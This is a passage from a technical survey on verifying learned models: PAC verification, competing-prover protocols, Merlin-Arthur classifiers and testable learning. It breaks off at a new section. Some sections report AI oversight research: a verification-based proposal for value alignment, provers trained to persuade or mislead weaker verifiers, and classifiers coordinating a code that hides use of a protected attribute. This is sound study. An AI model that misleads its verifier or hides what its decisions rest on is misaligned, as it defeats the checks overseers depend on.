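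- For k-juntas, the verifier finds a function nearly as good as the best k-junta from about 2ᵏ random examples, times a polynomial in k/ε. The learner they compare it with needs a number that grows with log n. Since log n grows so slowly, the saving is small unless n is enormous.
- For circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates, the verifier's error is within a factor of the lowest possible that grows as a power of log n. It needs more than a polynomial number of examples, though far fewer than an exponential number. No comparable method for learning these circuits from random examples alone is known, even when a circuit fits the data perfectly.

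### When labels are the main cost

A hospital may have plenty of scans but little radiologist time to label them. If the correct label is a fixed function of the scan, the hospital can ask a company to label the scans, then check a small number of the labels itself. Goldwasser and colleagues call this *query delegation*.

For example, the hospital could send 100,000 unlabelled scans to the company and have its own radiologists label 299 of them, chosen at random after the company returns its labels. If more than 1% of the company's labels are wrong, the hospital has a 95% chance of finding a mistake. If at most 1% are wrong, the measured error of every function is off by at most one percentage point. The function with the lowest error on the company's labels then has an error on the correct labels within two points of the best function's. The number of scans the radiologists must label grows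 as 1/ε and doesn't depend on the VC dimension, though the number of unlabelled scans does.

The hospital chose the scans itself and has checked the labels, so a proof of correct computation is now useful. The company can train the model and prove that it found the function with the fewest errors on that data. Gur and colleagues use such a proof to show that if the honest prover has unlimited computing power, the verifier needs only on the order of 1/ε labelled examples for any class and any distribution. The lower bound for balanced functions still holds, because it counts every input the verifier draws, while the new bound counts only labelled ones. The efficiency condition matters because without it, the verifier needs few labels for every class, but the honest prover may have to do an infeasible amount of work.

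### Matching a particular algorithm

Many useful algorithms aren't guaranteed to find a near-best function. Mutreja and Shafer therefore define a version of PAC verification that compares the output with a particular algorithm instead of the best function in a class. The loss of the verifier's hypothesis must be at most ε above the algorithm's average loss. They use the average because the verifier doesn't see the data from any one run and so can't know how well that run went.

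One protocol works for *statistical query algorithms*, which use the data only through approximate averages, such as the share of patients who are over 60 and ill. The verifier runs the algorithm, asks the prover for the averages, and checks the answers with an identity test. If a batch of questions divides the inputs into s cells, the check takes about √s/τ² examples, where τ is the required precision. Answering the questions directly takes s/τ² examples if the batch asks about every combination of cells. For s = 10,000 and τ = 0.01, the check takes about 1 million examples instead of 100 million.

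The saving disappears if there are only a few unrelated questions. Forty yes/no questions can divide the inputs into about a trillion cells, so √s is about a million. But the verifier could estimate the forty averages itself, using a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. Mutreja and Shafer suggest protocols for specific algorithms as future work, and mention neural networks trained by gradient descent as an example of learning without a provable guarantee.

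### A proposal for AI safety

The first version of the PAC verification paper, which Goldwasser and colleagues posted in April 2020, had an appendix titled "Towards a Formal Theory of AI Safety". The September 2020 version omits it. The appendix concerns the *value alignment problem*, which is how to ensure that an AI system's goals match its designers' goals. It repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a system told to cure cancer gives millions of people tumours so it can experiment on them.

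Rules that exclude every outcome of this kind are hard to write. A system could learn people's preferences instead, but its designers would have to check what it had learned without a correct description to compare it with. Goldwasser and colleagues propose treating this as a verification problem. The class C contains the possible policies for the system, and L(h) measures how bad policy h is by human standards. Nobody can write L down, but designers can estimate it at some points, for example by asking many people to rate hypothetical behaviour. A learning component proposes a policy, and a prover tries to convince a separate verifier that L(h) ≤ L(C) + ε. The designers activate the system only if the verifier accepts.

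A footnote mentions the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection that it is inconsistent to imagine a system clever enough to defeat human resistance but foolish enough to misunderstand its instructions badly. Goldwasser and colleagues reply that even a system with a patchy understanding of people could do considerable harm.

An advantage of the proposal is that the verifier needs no formal description of human preferences, just as it needs no formula for a tumour to measure a scan classifier's error. But the appendix is an informal sketch and gives no protocol for a realistic class of policies. The protocols for classifiers rely on random examples from the distribution that defines the loss. For an AI system, these examples would have to represent the situations it will meet after activation, including those it causes, but a survey can cover only situations that somebody thought to describe.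 Respondents would also have to foresee the consequences of the behaviour they rate.

Even a valid proof would show only that the learned policy is close to the best in its class. If every policy in the class is dangerous, so is the best one. And if L is an average over situations, a policy with a very low loss could still do something catastrophic in a rare situation.

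## Checking a model with two competing provers

In PAC verification, a buyer hears from one company and has to use the buyer's own data to catch that company's false statements. A hospital choosing between two vendors can use their rivalry instead. If one vendor makes a false claim about a scan, the other gains by pointing it out, and the hospital can settle the dispute by diagnosing a single patient.

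Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, turn this idea into a protocol for choosing the better of two models. The verifier can run both models but need not see their code. Two provers answer its questions. One of them is honest, but the verifier doesn't know which. Whatever the dishonest prover does, the verifier very probably chooses a model h with

L(h) ≤ (1 + ε) × the smaller of the two models' losses.

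Their example is a researcher comparing two models that predict how proteins interact. To check one prediction, the researcher may have to make the proteins, purify them and image them with an electron microscope. Under the protocol, the verifier has to run at most one such experiment.

### Settling disputes with one lookup

The verifier asks both provers for every true label it needs. If their answers match, the label must be correct, because one of the provers is honest. The first time they differ, the verifier finds the true label itself, learns which prover lied, and relies on the other from then on. It therefore has to find at most one label itself, while the hospital that hired a single labelling company had to check 299.

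This saving depends on one prover being honest. If both vendors bought their labels from the same careless company, their answers would match even when wrong, so the hospital would check nothing. Canetti and colleagues suggest that provers with opposing goals often give the same protection as an honest one. They note that a similar protocol with competing provers is already used commercially to check outsourced computations.

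### Finding the inputs on which the models differ

Random examples reveal little about which of two models is better if both rarely err. Suppose model A is wrong on one input in a million and model B on two. The verifier would need millions of labelled random examples to see even a few errors. But the models disagree on at most three inputs in a million, and B is wrong on at least two thirds of those. If the verifier checked 101 randomly chosen disagreements, the probability that B would be right on most of them is below one in a thousand.

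If one model's loss is more than 1 + ε times the other's, the worse model is wrong on more than (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) of the inputs where the two disagree. For ε = 0.1, that fraction is about 52.4%, and about 1,200 disagreements are enough to identify the better model with 95% confidence, however rare disagreements are.

The difficulty is drawing disagreements at random. With 100 yes/no attributes there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs, far too many for the verifier to search. A dishonest prover could supply only disagreements on which its preferred model is right. The verifier therefore needs a way to check how many disagreements there are. If all inputs are equally likely, it works as follows:

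1. One prover states the total number of disagreements, and how many of them have the first attribute present and how many have it absent.
2. The other prover names a half for which the stated number is false, if there is one.
3. The first prover divides that half by the second attribute, and the process continues.
4. After 100 rounds, a single input remains. The verifier runs both models on it and checks the claim.

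If the total is false, the number for at least one half must also be false, so an honest challenger can follow the error down to a single input. If every number is true, no challenge can succeed. The provers then swap roles, and the verifier accepts the total that the opposing prover could not refute.

To draw a random disagreement, the verifier fixes an order for the inputs and picks a random number, such as 4,217. A prover names the 4,217th disagreement in that order, and the verifier uses the same procedure to confirm that exactly 4,216 disagreements come before it. If some inputs are more likely than others, the provers add up probabilities instead of counting disagreements.

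When errors vary in size, as they do for predicted distances, one huge error can outweigh many small ones. The verifier then draws inputs with probability proportional to the distance between the two provers' predictions, and the guarantee weakens from a factor of 1 + ε to 3 + ε.

### What a single prover could hide

Canetti and colleagues state that a comparable guarantee with one prover would require the verifier to look up the true label of almost every input. With query delegation, for example, the verifier must check about 1/η labels to keep the added error below η. A guarantee within a factor of 1 + ε allows no added error, because if one model is perfect, the verifier must choose a perfect model. If the models differ on one input in 10³⁰, η must be below 10⁻³⁰, and the verifier needs about as many labels as there are inputs.

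They give no theorem that covers every single-prover protocol. The verifier's main difficulty may be that it sees the models' outputs on only some inputs. A single prover could report one input where models A and B disagree and A is right, but omit three where B is right. To find the omitted inputs, the verifier would have to run the models on almost every input, but it would then need only a few true labels to compare them.

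A second prover is less useful when the verifier can read the whole problem. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, list which problems different protocols can handle in principle. One prover answering many rounds of questions can handle the same problems as two provers debating each other, namely those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

### The provers' work

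The verifier's work grows only polynomially with the number of attributes, but an honest prover may have to run both models on all 10³⁰ inputs to find the disagreements. Canetti and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no general protocol can avoid this kind of work for the prover, even if everyone can read the models' code.

The proof starts with a logical formula. One model outputs 1 when the formula and its first variable are both true. The other outputs 1 when the formula is true and its first variable is false. If no assignment satisfies the formula, both models always output 0, so the verifier can only guess which model produced the labels. If some assignment satisfies it, the models differ and the verifier must usually identify the right one. Running the protocol several times, with labels from a randomly chosen model, therefore shows whether the formula is satisfiable.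 Since this problem is NP-complete, fast provers would imply a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in NP.

The provers can work quickly if each model depends on only a few known inputs (a junta). If two models use ten inputs each, the provers have to check only about a million combinations.

The verifier must also be able to look up the true label and the probability of any input. Without either ability, it needs on the order of 1/η examples to keep the added error below η. A hospital has neither, because it can't diagnose an invented scan or calculate how likely a particular scan is. It can still use a version of the protocol that allows some added error.

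Suppose the hospital wants to avoid choosing a model whose error rate is more than twice the other's plus 0.1 percentage points. If one model is that much worse, the two disagree on more than 0.1% of scans, so the hospital will almost certainly find 101 disagreements among 150,000 unlabelled scans. The vendors supply the diagnoses for those 101 scans, and the hospital checks at most one. Without the vendors' help, it would need 101 diagnoses of its own, so most of the reduction in the hospital's diagnostic work comes from looking only at disagreements.

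The result is a comparison on one distribution, so both models may be bad, and the better one may rely on the scanner's mark. The hospital could instead compare them on scans whose surroundings come from other patients, assuming that the lung region still determines the diagnosis. A model that uses only the mark would then do badly. But somebody would first have to suspect that a model relies on the surroundings.

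### Provers that select features

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses two competing provers to identify the evidence behind a classifier's decisions. One prover, Merlin, selects a small part of the input, such as a few pixels, that supports the correct class. The other, Morgana, selects a part that might lead to the wrong class. The classifier, Arthur, sees only the selected part, doesn't know who selected it, and may answer "don't know".

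Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a code. Suppose every photograph of a boat or an island contains both sea and sky. Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would classify every photograph correctly, although neither patch contains information about the class. Morgana breaks this code by sending the sky from a photograph of a boat. Arthur then has to answer "don't know" to such patches, so Merlin has to find better evidence.

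Wäldchen and colleagues measure two quantities on held-out data:

- **Completeness:** in each class, Arthur answers correctly on at least a fraction 1 − ε_c of inputs when Merlin selects the feature.
- **Soundness:** in each class, Arthur names the wrong class on at most a fraction ε_s of inputs when Morgana selects the feature.

They use these to bound the *precision* of Merlin's features. To define precision, take a random input and the feature that Merlin selects from it, then draw another random input that contains the same feature. The precision is the probability that both inputs belong to the same class. If the two classes are equally common, uninformative features have a precision of 1/2. The bound is

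precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. The constants κ and α describe ways in which Arthur can seem sound even when the features are uninformative. If ε_c = ε_s = 0.05 and κ, α and B are all 1, the precision is at least 0.90. On average, a feature then provides at least 0.53 of the one bit needed to identify the class.

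### When the bound fails

The constant κ, called *asymmetric feature correlation*, is large when many features occur separately in one class but together in a few inputs of the other. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example with 14 pictures. The first class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture of six fruits. The second has six pictures of one fruit each, and one picture of all six fish. Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This fails only for the two pictures with six objects, which are also the only ones Morgana can exploit, so ε_c and ε_s are both 1/7. But each fish appears once in each class, so the true precision is 1/2.

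In this example κ is 6, and the bound correctly gives a precision of at least 0.36. With κ = 1, it would give at least 0.71, which is false. Using κ = 6 in the earlier calculation lowers the guaranteed precision from 0.90 to 0.71 and the guaranteed information to 0.13 bits.

Nobody knows how to calculate κ for a realistic dataset. It can't exceed the number of features in one input, which for image patches of a fixed size is roughly the number of pixels. For a 784-pixel image, this limit is too weak to be useful, because guaranteeing a precision of 0.90 would require that Morgana fool Arthur on no more than about one image in 16,000. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ is small, and conjecture that even if a dataset has a set of features that makes κ large, Merlin would find it hard to discover.

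The *relative success rate*, α, is Morgana's success rate divided by Merlin's on inputs that contain features Merlin uses. A weak Morgana makes Arthur look sounder than he is. If she succeeds a tenth as often as Merlin, the guaranteed precision in the earlier calculation falls from 0.90 to 0.61. An auditor therefore needs a Morgana about as powerful as the vendor's Merlin. For small tables of data, Morgana can try every set of features. A person's record in the Census Income dataset has 14 attributes, so there are only 3,432 sets of seven to try. An exhaustive search is impossible for images, and a feature may be easy to find in one class and hard to find in the other.

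The theorem also assumes that there are only two classes and that every input belongs to exactly one of them.

### Experiments with Merlin and Morgana

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the bound on pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, such as 2 and 4. Small features recur in these images, so the researchers could measure precision directly. For instance, one feature that Merlin selected from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s. The measured precision was always above the bound, which supports the assumption about κ and α for this dataset. The bound was close to the measured value when Merlin could send many pixels but far below it when he could send very few. In more complex images, a feature large enough to indicate the class rarely appears twice, so researchers can't check the bound this way.

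Another experiment simulated an employer who wants to hire only men and hide it. The team removed marital status and relationship from the Census data, since both strongly indicate a person's sex. They then trained Arthur to identify men from one attribute selected by Merlin, and penalized Merlin for selecting "sex". Without a soundness requirement, Merlin sent "education" for men and "hours per week" for women, and Arthur learned to tell them apart by which attribute he received. When the team required at least 90% soundness, Merlin went back to sending "sex". A larger penalty stopped this, but Arthur's accuracy then fell to 45%, which is close to chance.

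Six common explanation methods failed a similar test. The team trained ordinary networks to identify a person's sex while hiding their use of that attribute. The networks stayed above 98% accuracy, compared with 75% for networks without access to the attribute. None of the methods strongly highlighted "sex".

When the team put marital status and relationship back, Merlin avoided "sex" by relying mostly on "relationship", and Arthur was right 71% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, because "relationship" contains information about a person's sex. An auditor can see that Merlin uses "relationship", but somebody still has to decide whether an employer should be allowed to use it.

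### Informative features and intended features

A shortcut feature can also satisfy the theorem. If the scanner's mark indicates the correct class for 99.5% of scans in each class, and Merlin always sends the corner where the mark would be, then ε_c and ε_s are both 0.005. With κ, α and B equal to 1, the guaranteed precision is 0.99. The classifier passes without using any part of the image that shows the lungs, but an inspector can see that Merlin sends only the corner.

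As in the resampling test, a patch of lung doesn't show whether Arthur uses the shape of a tumour or the brightness of the tissue. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applies the same method to encodings of concepts instead of raw pixels. This may make the evidence easier to interpret, but the inspector then has to trust that the encodings represent the concepts correctly.

The guarantee also doesn't transfer to an ordinary network that reads the whole scan. A Merlin-Arthur classifier trained on the same data might show that small patches of lung predict the disease well, even if the network uses the mark instead. A checker could put the network in Arthur's place and feed it only the selected pixels, but the result would apply only to the network's answers to those partial images, and its answers to complete scans could depend on something else.

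### Trained provers and verifiers

The protocol for comparing two models works against any dishonest prover, as long as the other prover is honest. In a trained system, by contrast, researchers measure soundness against the particular provers they trained. Hammond and Adam-Day trained language models to check whether Python programs met their specifications, using a set of programs in which half contained a subtle bug. GPT-4o was the prover, and the smaller GPT-4o mini was the verifier.

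All the protocols improved on a verifier trained alone. The largest gains in accuracy, around 11%, came from a single prover that answered several rounds of questions and from two provers that shared a goal but couldn't communicate. Debate between opposing provers improved accuracy less.

Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases in which the verifier was wrong every time. The two provers that couldn't communicate did best on this measure at first. They then changed the training to sometimes replace the verifier's guess with the true answer. This reduced persistent failures for every protocol, and debate did particularly well. The change also made the verifier trained alone much more accurate, so part of the original gain may have come from problems in training that verifier. The researchers warn that their methods do not yet guarantee safety, and that training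 a prover this way partly means training it to mislead a weaker system.

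## Learning that checks its own assumptions

In PAC verification, a prover supplies the evidence that a model is nearly the best in its class. Without a prover, this evidence has to come from the learning algorithm, but the fastest algorithms have guarantees only for certain kinds of input. For halfspaces with noisy labels, every known algorithm that works for all distributions takes time exponential in the number of measurements, n. For Gaussian inputs, a much faster algorithm finds a near-best halfspace in about n^(1/ε²) steps, which is polynomial in n for any fixed ε. On other inputs, its output may be poor, and the user may have no way to tell.

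### Guarantees that nobody can check

*A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari, 2022) explains why no finite sample can confirm that inputs are Gaussian. Suppose someone draws a million points from a Gaussian, and every input is then chosen at random from that list. This distribution is as far from Gaussian as possible, because a Gaussian gives any fixed list of points a probability of zero. But a sample of 100 inputs contains a repeat only about 0.5% of the time, and without a repeat it looks exactly like a sample from a Gaussian. The same argument works for larger samples if the list is longer.

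A learner can therefore meet a guarantee using little data but need much more to certify it. *Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) gives an example with n possible inputs, where each function in the class gives the same label to all but at most √n of them. If all inputs are equally likely, a learner can see one labelled example and predict that label for every input. With n = 1,000,000, its average error is at most about 0.2%. But if the exceptional inputs are very common, this prediction may nearly always be wrong. Ruling that out takes on the order of √n unlabelled inputs, or 1,000 in this case.

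Dughmi and Pour also ask how well a learner can do without being given the distribution. They prove that it can roughly match the best error that unlabelled data could certify for a learner designed for that distribution. It needs about the square of the number of examples, and no learner can do much better.

In their setting, some function in the class labels the data perfectly, so a held-out set would also show whether the learner had succeeded. A held-out set wouldn't show this with noisy labels, because a high error can have more than one cause. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022) point out in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* that an error of 25% on fresh examples may mean that no function in the class does much better, or that the inputs violated the learner's assumption and the learner missed a nearly perfect function.

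Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proposed *testable learning* to deal with this problem. The algorithm receives labelled examples and either outputs a hypothesis h or rejects. It must meet two conditions:

- *Soundness:* whatever the distribution, the algorithm outputs an h with L(h) > L(C) + ε only with small probability.
- *Completeness:* if the inputs follow the assumed distribution, the algorithm rejects only with small probability, whatever the labels are.

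The algorithm may accept inputs that violate the assumption, as long as its hypothesis is near-best. So it only has to check the properties of the distribution that matter for its class.

### Matching moments

The fast algorithm for halfspaces fits a polynomial of limited degree to the labels, +1 or −1, and predicts +1 wherever the polynomial exceeds a threshold. This works if every halfspace has such a polynomial close to it on most inputs. The polynomial is inaccurate very near the boundary, because it can't jump from −1 to +1, and for extreme inputs, because it grows without limit. Gaussian data contain few inputs of either kind, whatever the direction of the boundary.

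Rubinfeld and Vasilyan test for this using *moments*, which are averages of products of the measurements. For example, the averages of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₁⁴ under the standard Gaussian are 1, 0 and 3. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Reject if extreme values of any measurement are too common. Otherwise, discard the inputs that contain them.
2. Estimate every moment up to a certain degree, and reject if any differs from the Gaussian's by more than a tiny amount.
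3. Fit the polynomial and output the resulting hypothesis.

If the moments match those of a Gaussian, then provably few inputs lie near the boundary of any halfspace or very far from it. The uniform distribution over a long enough list of points drawn from a Gaussian will usually pass this moment test, even though it is far from Gaussian, and the fitted polynomial works for it too.

This method takes about n^(1/ε⁴) examples and steps. Gollakota and colleagues reduced this to n^(1/ε²), the same as for the ordinary algorithm, by using *sandwiching polynomials*. Each halfspace has two such polynomials, one never below it and one never above it, with a small average gap between them under the Gaussian. The average of a polynomial is a weighted sum of moments, so if the real distribution's moments match the Gaussian's closely enough, the average gap is small under the real distribution too. Both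 polynomials are then close to the halfspace, because it lies between them. A single polynomial that is close to the halfspace under the Gaussian may not be close under the real distribution, because moments don't determine its average distance from the halfspace.

The same method works for any class with suitable sandwiching polynomials, such as functions that combine k halfspaces. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) lowered the polynomial degree needed for these functions from exponential in k to about k⁵.

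For halfspaces, then, the check adds little to the computation needed for learning, but learning already takes an enormous amount. With 100 measurements and ε = 0.1, the degree is on the order of 100, and there are about 10⁵⁹ moments of degree 100 or less. The test is also strict enough to reject any dataset that contains a yes/no attribute coded as +1 or −1, because that attribute has a fourth moment of 1 instead of the Gaussian's 3. As with the distribution-robust tester of Chen and colleagues, the completeness guarantee doesn't cover data that are only roughly Gaussian.

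### Classes for which certification costs more

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan also proved that for some classes, testable learning needs far more examples than ordinary agnostic learning under the same assumption. These classes include *convex sets* (functions that are positive exactly on some convex region) and monotone functions. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents, except for the 0.01, which comes from their theorems for large n.

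| Class | Assumed inputs | Ordinary agnostic learning | Testable learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces | Gaussian | n^(1/ε²) | n^(1/ε²) |
| Convex sets | Gaussian | n^(√n/ε⁴) | more than 2^(0.01n) |
| Monotone functions | Uniform yes/no attributes | 2^(√n/ε²) | more than 2^(0.01n) |

For a fixed ε, the exponent grows roughly as √n for ordinary learning and at least in proportion to n for testable learning. The lower bounds are on the number of examples, so more computing power would not help.

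The proof for monotone functions uses a fixed list of inputs again. Suppose that each patient's record has 100 yes/no attributes, and compare two populations:

- *Random records:* every attribute and every label is an independent coin toss. All functions have an error of 50%, so any hypothesis is near-best. The inputs satisfy the assumption, so the algorithm must not reject.
- *Listed records:* somebody has drawn 100,000 random records and tossed a coin once to fix the label of each. Every patient has one of these records.

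The probability that two random records are comparable, meaning that one has all of the other's attributes, is about 6 in 10 trillion. So there is a 99.7% chance that no two of the 100,000 listed records are comparable, in which case some monotone function matches all of their labels.

With 100 examples, an algorithm has a 5% chance of drawing a repeated record from the list. Without a repeat, it can't distinguish the two populations, so it must output a hypothesis for both. But it has the labels of at most 100 listed records, so its hypothesis is wrong for about half of the patients, even though some monotone function labels every patient correctly.

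The list can grow exponentially with n. For convex sets, it contains points drawn from a Gaussian. In high dimensions, these points all lie at nearly the same distance from the centre, and once a few are removed, none lies in the convex hull of the others. A convex region can therefore include any subset of the remaining points and exclude the rest.

An ordinary learner for uniform inputs is allowed to fail on the listed records. When the inputs are uniform, polynomials of degree about √n closely approximate every monotone function, and the learner can fit one. Gollakota and colleagues point out that sandwiching polynomials for these classes must have either degree nearly n or huge coefficients, so matching low-degree moments isn't enough.

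Some classes more complex than halfspaces don't have this gap. *Testably Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2024) considers functions that compare a polynomial of fixed degree with a threshold. Under the Gaussian assumption, testably learning these functions takes time n^poly(1/ε), so there is no comparable jump in running time.

### How well a class fits random labels

The listed records fool the algorithm because monotone functions can fit so many coin tosses. *Rademacher complexity* measures this ability. Draw m inputs from the distribution, label each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the function in the class that agrees with the most labels. If it agrees with 60% of them, it scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The Rademacher complexity is the average score over many repetitions:

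R_m = average of max |σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₘf(xₘ)| / m, where the maximum is over functions f in the class.

Here the σ's are the coin tosses and f outputs +1 or −1. Because of the absolute value, a function that disagrees with most of the tosses also scores highly. A class that can fit any labels has R_m = 1. For monotone functions on 100,000 random records with 100 attributes, R_m is almost exactly 1.

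Gollakota and colleagues prove that this quantity determines how many examples testable learning needs, up to a square:

- If R_m ≤ ε/5, then m examples plus on the order of 1/ε² are enough.
- If R_M ≥ 5ε, and M is at least on the order of 1/ε², then the algorithm needs at least on the order of √M examples.

The algorithm that achieves the upper bound measures how well the class can fit random labels on its sample. It rejects if the fit is too good, and otherwise outputs the function with the fewest errors. If no function in the class fits random labels well, every function's error on the sample is close to its true error, a property called *uniform convergence*. The algorithm never checks directly whether the inputs are Gaussian or uniform. The proof of the lower bound draws examples from a list of M inputs with random labels, because an algorithm that sees far fewer than √M examples is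 unlikely to see any input twice.

Ordinary learning under a known distribution can succeed without uniform convergence, and can need far fewer examples than uniform convergence requires. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) explains the method, which comes from a 1991 paper by Benedek and Itai. The learner first lists functions so that every function in the class differs from at least one listed function on at most a fraction ε of inputs. It then uses the labelled examples to choose the best function on the list. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the length of the shortest such list, which is called the *metric entropy* of the class.

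For example, if blood test readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then for any possible cutoff, one of the 50 cutoffs 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99 agrees with it on at least 99% of readings. But suppose all the readings lie between 0.500 and 0.501. Each of the 50 cutoffs then gives every patient the same label, and if the correct cutoff is 0.5005, each may be wrong about half of them. A few unlabelled readings would reveal this. For monotone functions, a similar failure can go undetected until the algorithm has enough examples for some to repeat.

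Large neural networks can also fit random labels on their training data, so their Rademacher complexity at that sample size is close to 1. The upper bound therefore gives no certificate that a network is near-best. For a class that can fit random labels on a million images, the lower bound shows only that testable learning needs on the order of 1,000 examples. Gollakota and colleagues note that such networks often perform well on new data anyway.

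### What queries can add

An auditor who wants to imitate a trained model with a simpler function can run the model on any input. Such queries can make ordinary learning under a known distribution much faster. With queries and uniform inputs, an algorithm can learn k-juntas (functions that depend on at most k of their n input bits) in time 2^O(k) · poly(n). Theorists believe that learning them from random examples with noisy labels requires time n^Ω(k).

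Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, prove that testable learning can't benefit from queries in this way. If a testable learner with queries runs in time t, then some ordinary agnostic learner that uses only random examples from the assumed distribution runs in time polynomial in t.

The proof uses the testable learner to solve *refutation*, the problem of deciding whether the labels of some random examples follow a function in the class or are coin tosses. Suppose the inputs are uniform and nobody can answer queries. The procedure generates an answer for each input by tossing a coin, and reuses it if that input comes up again. It gives the learner only the examples whose real label matches the generated answer.

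If the real labels are coin tosses, this removes about half of the examples at random. The remaining inputs are still uniform, so the learner must output a hypothesis, which will be wrong about half the time on new inputs. If the real labels follow a function g in the class, all the remaining examples agree with g. The learner must either output an accurate hypothesis or reject because the inputs are no longer uniform, and both outcomes show that the labels aren't coin tosses. The invented answers contain no information about g, so the queries can't have helped. An earlier result turns any refutation algorithm into an agnostic learner.

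This theorem compares testable learning with ordinary learning, so queries might still speed up testable learning when it is harder than ordinary learning. For monotone functions, testable learning takes more than 2^(0.01n) random examples, while refutation takes only about 2^√n. Lange and Qiao conjecture that queries give at most a polynomial speedup in such cases too, but this is still open.

Fitting a polynomial is improper learning, so an auditor who wants a halfspace or a small decision tree that people can inspect would get a complicated polynomial instead. Bun and colleagues use queries to make testable learning proper for both classes, and the running time depends on n in about the same way as before. Without queries, they can guarantee only an error of at most 3L(C) + ε.

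### Telling a distribution from a reference

Bun and colleagues' method separates the check on the inputs from the learning. They choose a reference distribution and a limited class of functions, called *distinguishers*. The distance between the real distribution and the reference is the largest difference that any distinguisher f can detect:

distance = max |Pr[f(x) = 1 under the real distribution] − Pr[f(x) = 1 under the reference]|.

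A tester must accept if the two distributions are the same and reject if this distance is greater than ε. For example, suppose researchers have records of patients with a disease and want to know whether it is more common in some subgroup that a small decision tree can describe. Suppose also that all combinations of attributes are equally common in the general population. Testing for every possible departure from uniformity takes about 2^(n/2) records, which is about 10¹⁵ for n = 100 attributes. If the distinguishers, here the small decision trees, have VC dimension d, on the order of d/ε² records are enough, or about 100,000 for d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1.

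The Rademacher complexity R_m of the distinguishers, measured on m samples from the reference distribution, gives more precise bounds on how many samples the tester needs. If R_m ≤ ε/16, then m plus on the order of 1/ε² samples are enough. If R_m > 4ε and m is at least on the order of 1/ε², the tester needs at least on the order of √m samples. Some classes come close to the upper bound and others to the lower one. For distinguishers that are positive on at most k intervals of a line, testing takes on the order of √k samples, while learning the same class takes on the order of k.

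A tester can use any testable learner to perform this kind of test. It gives the label 1 to samples from the real distribution and 0 to samples from the reference, mixes them in equal numbers and runs the learner. Suppose a subgroup contains 30% of the patients with the disease but 10% of the general population. The distance between the two distributions is then at least 0.2, and the rule "label 1 if in the subgroup" has an error of 40%. If the two distributions are the same, no rule has an error below 50%. The tester therefore rejects if the learner rejects or finds a hypothesis with an error clearly below 50%.

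In the other direction, a learner with queries can train on inputs from the reference distribution and use a tester to check that its hypothesis will do about as well on real inputs. Bun and colleagues obtain their proper learners this way.

The same task is useful in PAC verification, where a prover can describe the distribution of labelled examples and the verifier tests its own examples against the description. Each function in the class has a distinguisher that outputs 1 when the function mislabels an example, so the description only has to give nearly the right error for every function. For functions that are positive on at most k intervals, this lowers the number of examples the verifier needs from about √k/ε^2.5 to √k/ε², which is the best possible.

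Bun and colleagues also use this connection to prove a lower bound on the number of examples the verifier needs, even with an all-powerful prover. The bound applies to protocols that must succeed when the inputs follow an assumed distribution and must never be fooled under any other. If R_m > 4ε for a large enough m, the verifier needs at least on the order of √m examples. For monotone functions and uniform inputs, this is exponential in n.

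### Checking the inputs that a model will meet

Held-out error has a similar weakness because it applies only to inputs like those in the held-out set. In *testable learning with distribution shift*, the learner has labelled examples from one source, such as the hospital where a model was developed, and unlabelled inputs from another, such as the hospital that will use it. The learner either rejects the unlabelled inputs or outputs a classifier with a certificate that its error at the new hospital is nearly optimal. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives such algorithms for neural networks. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) relates this approach to one that abstains on individual inputs instead of rejecting the whole set.

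Such a certificate can't cover every change. If the new hospital's doctors define the disease differently, the scans may look the same while the correct labels change, and no test of unlabelled scans can detect this.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan propose a similar standard for explaining why an algorithm works in practice. A theorem that assumes Gaussian inputs explains success on real data only if a practical tester for that assumption accepts the data using the inputs alone. Without this condition, any theorem with a conveniently chosen assumption could serve as an explanation.

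The result of such a test depends heavily on which distinguishers it uses. Suppose that half of the scans at the first hospital have the scanner's mark, half show a diseased lung, and the mark and the disease are either both present or both absent in 99.5% of scans. At the second hospital, each is still present in half of the scans, but they are unrelated. A classifier that uses only the mark has an error of 0.5% at the first hospital and 50% at the second. Distinguishers based on the mark alone or the lung alone find no difference between the hospitals. The distinguisher "has the mark and a healthy lung" is true of about 0.25% of scans at the first hospital and 25% at the second, so 20 scans would probably reveal the change. But to use it, the checker needs a way to recognize a healthy lung without relying on the mark, which is what the classifier was supposed to learn.

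## Auditing a classifier for a mistreated subgroup

A classifier with a low average error can still treat one group much worse than everyone else. A hospital that can name the group in advance can count the classifier's errors on that group. If it only suspects that some group fares badly, it has to search all the groups that a simple rule can describe, such as "women over 60 with diabetes". *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) proved that this search is computationally equivalent to a form of agnostic learning.

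### Checking one named group

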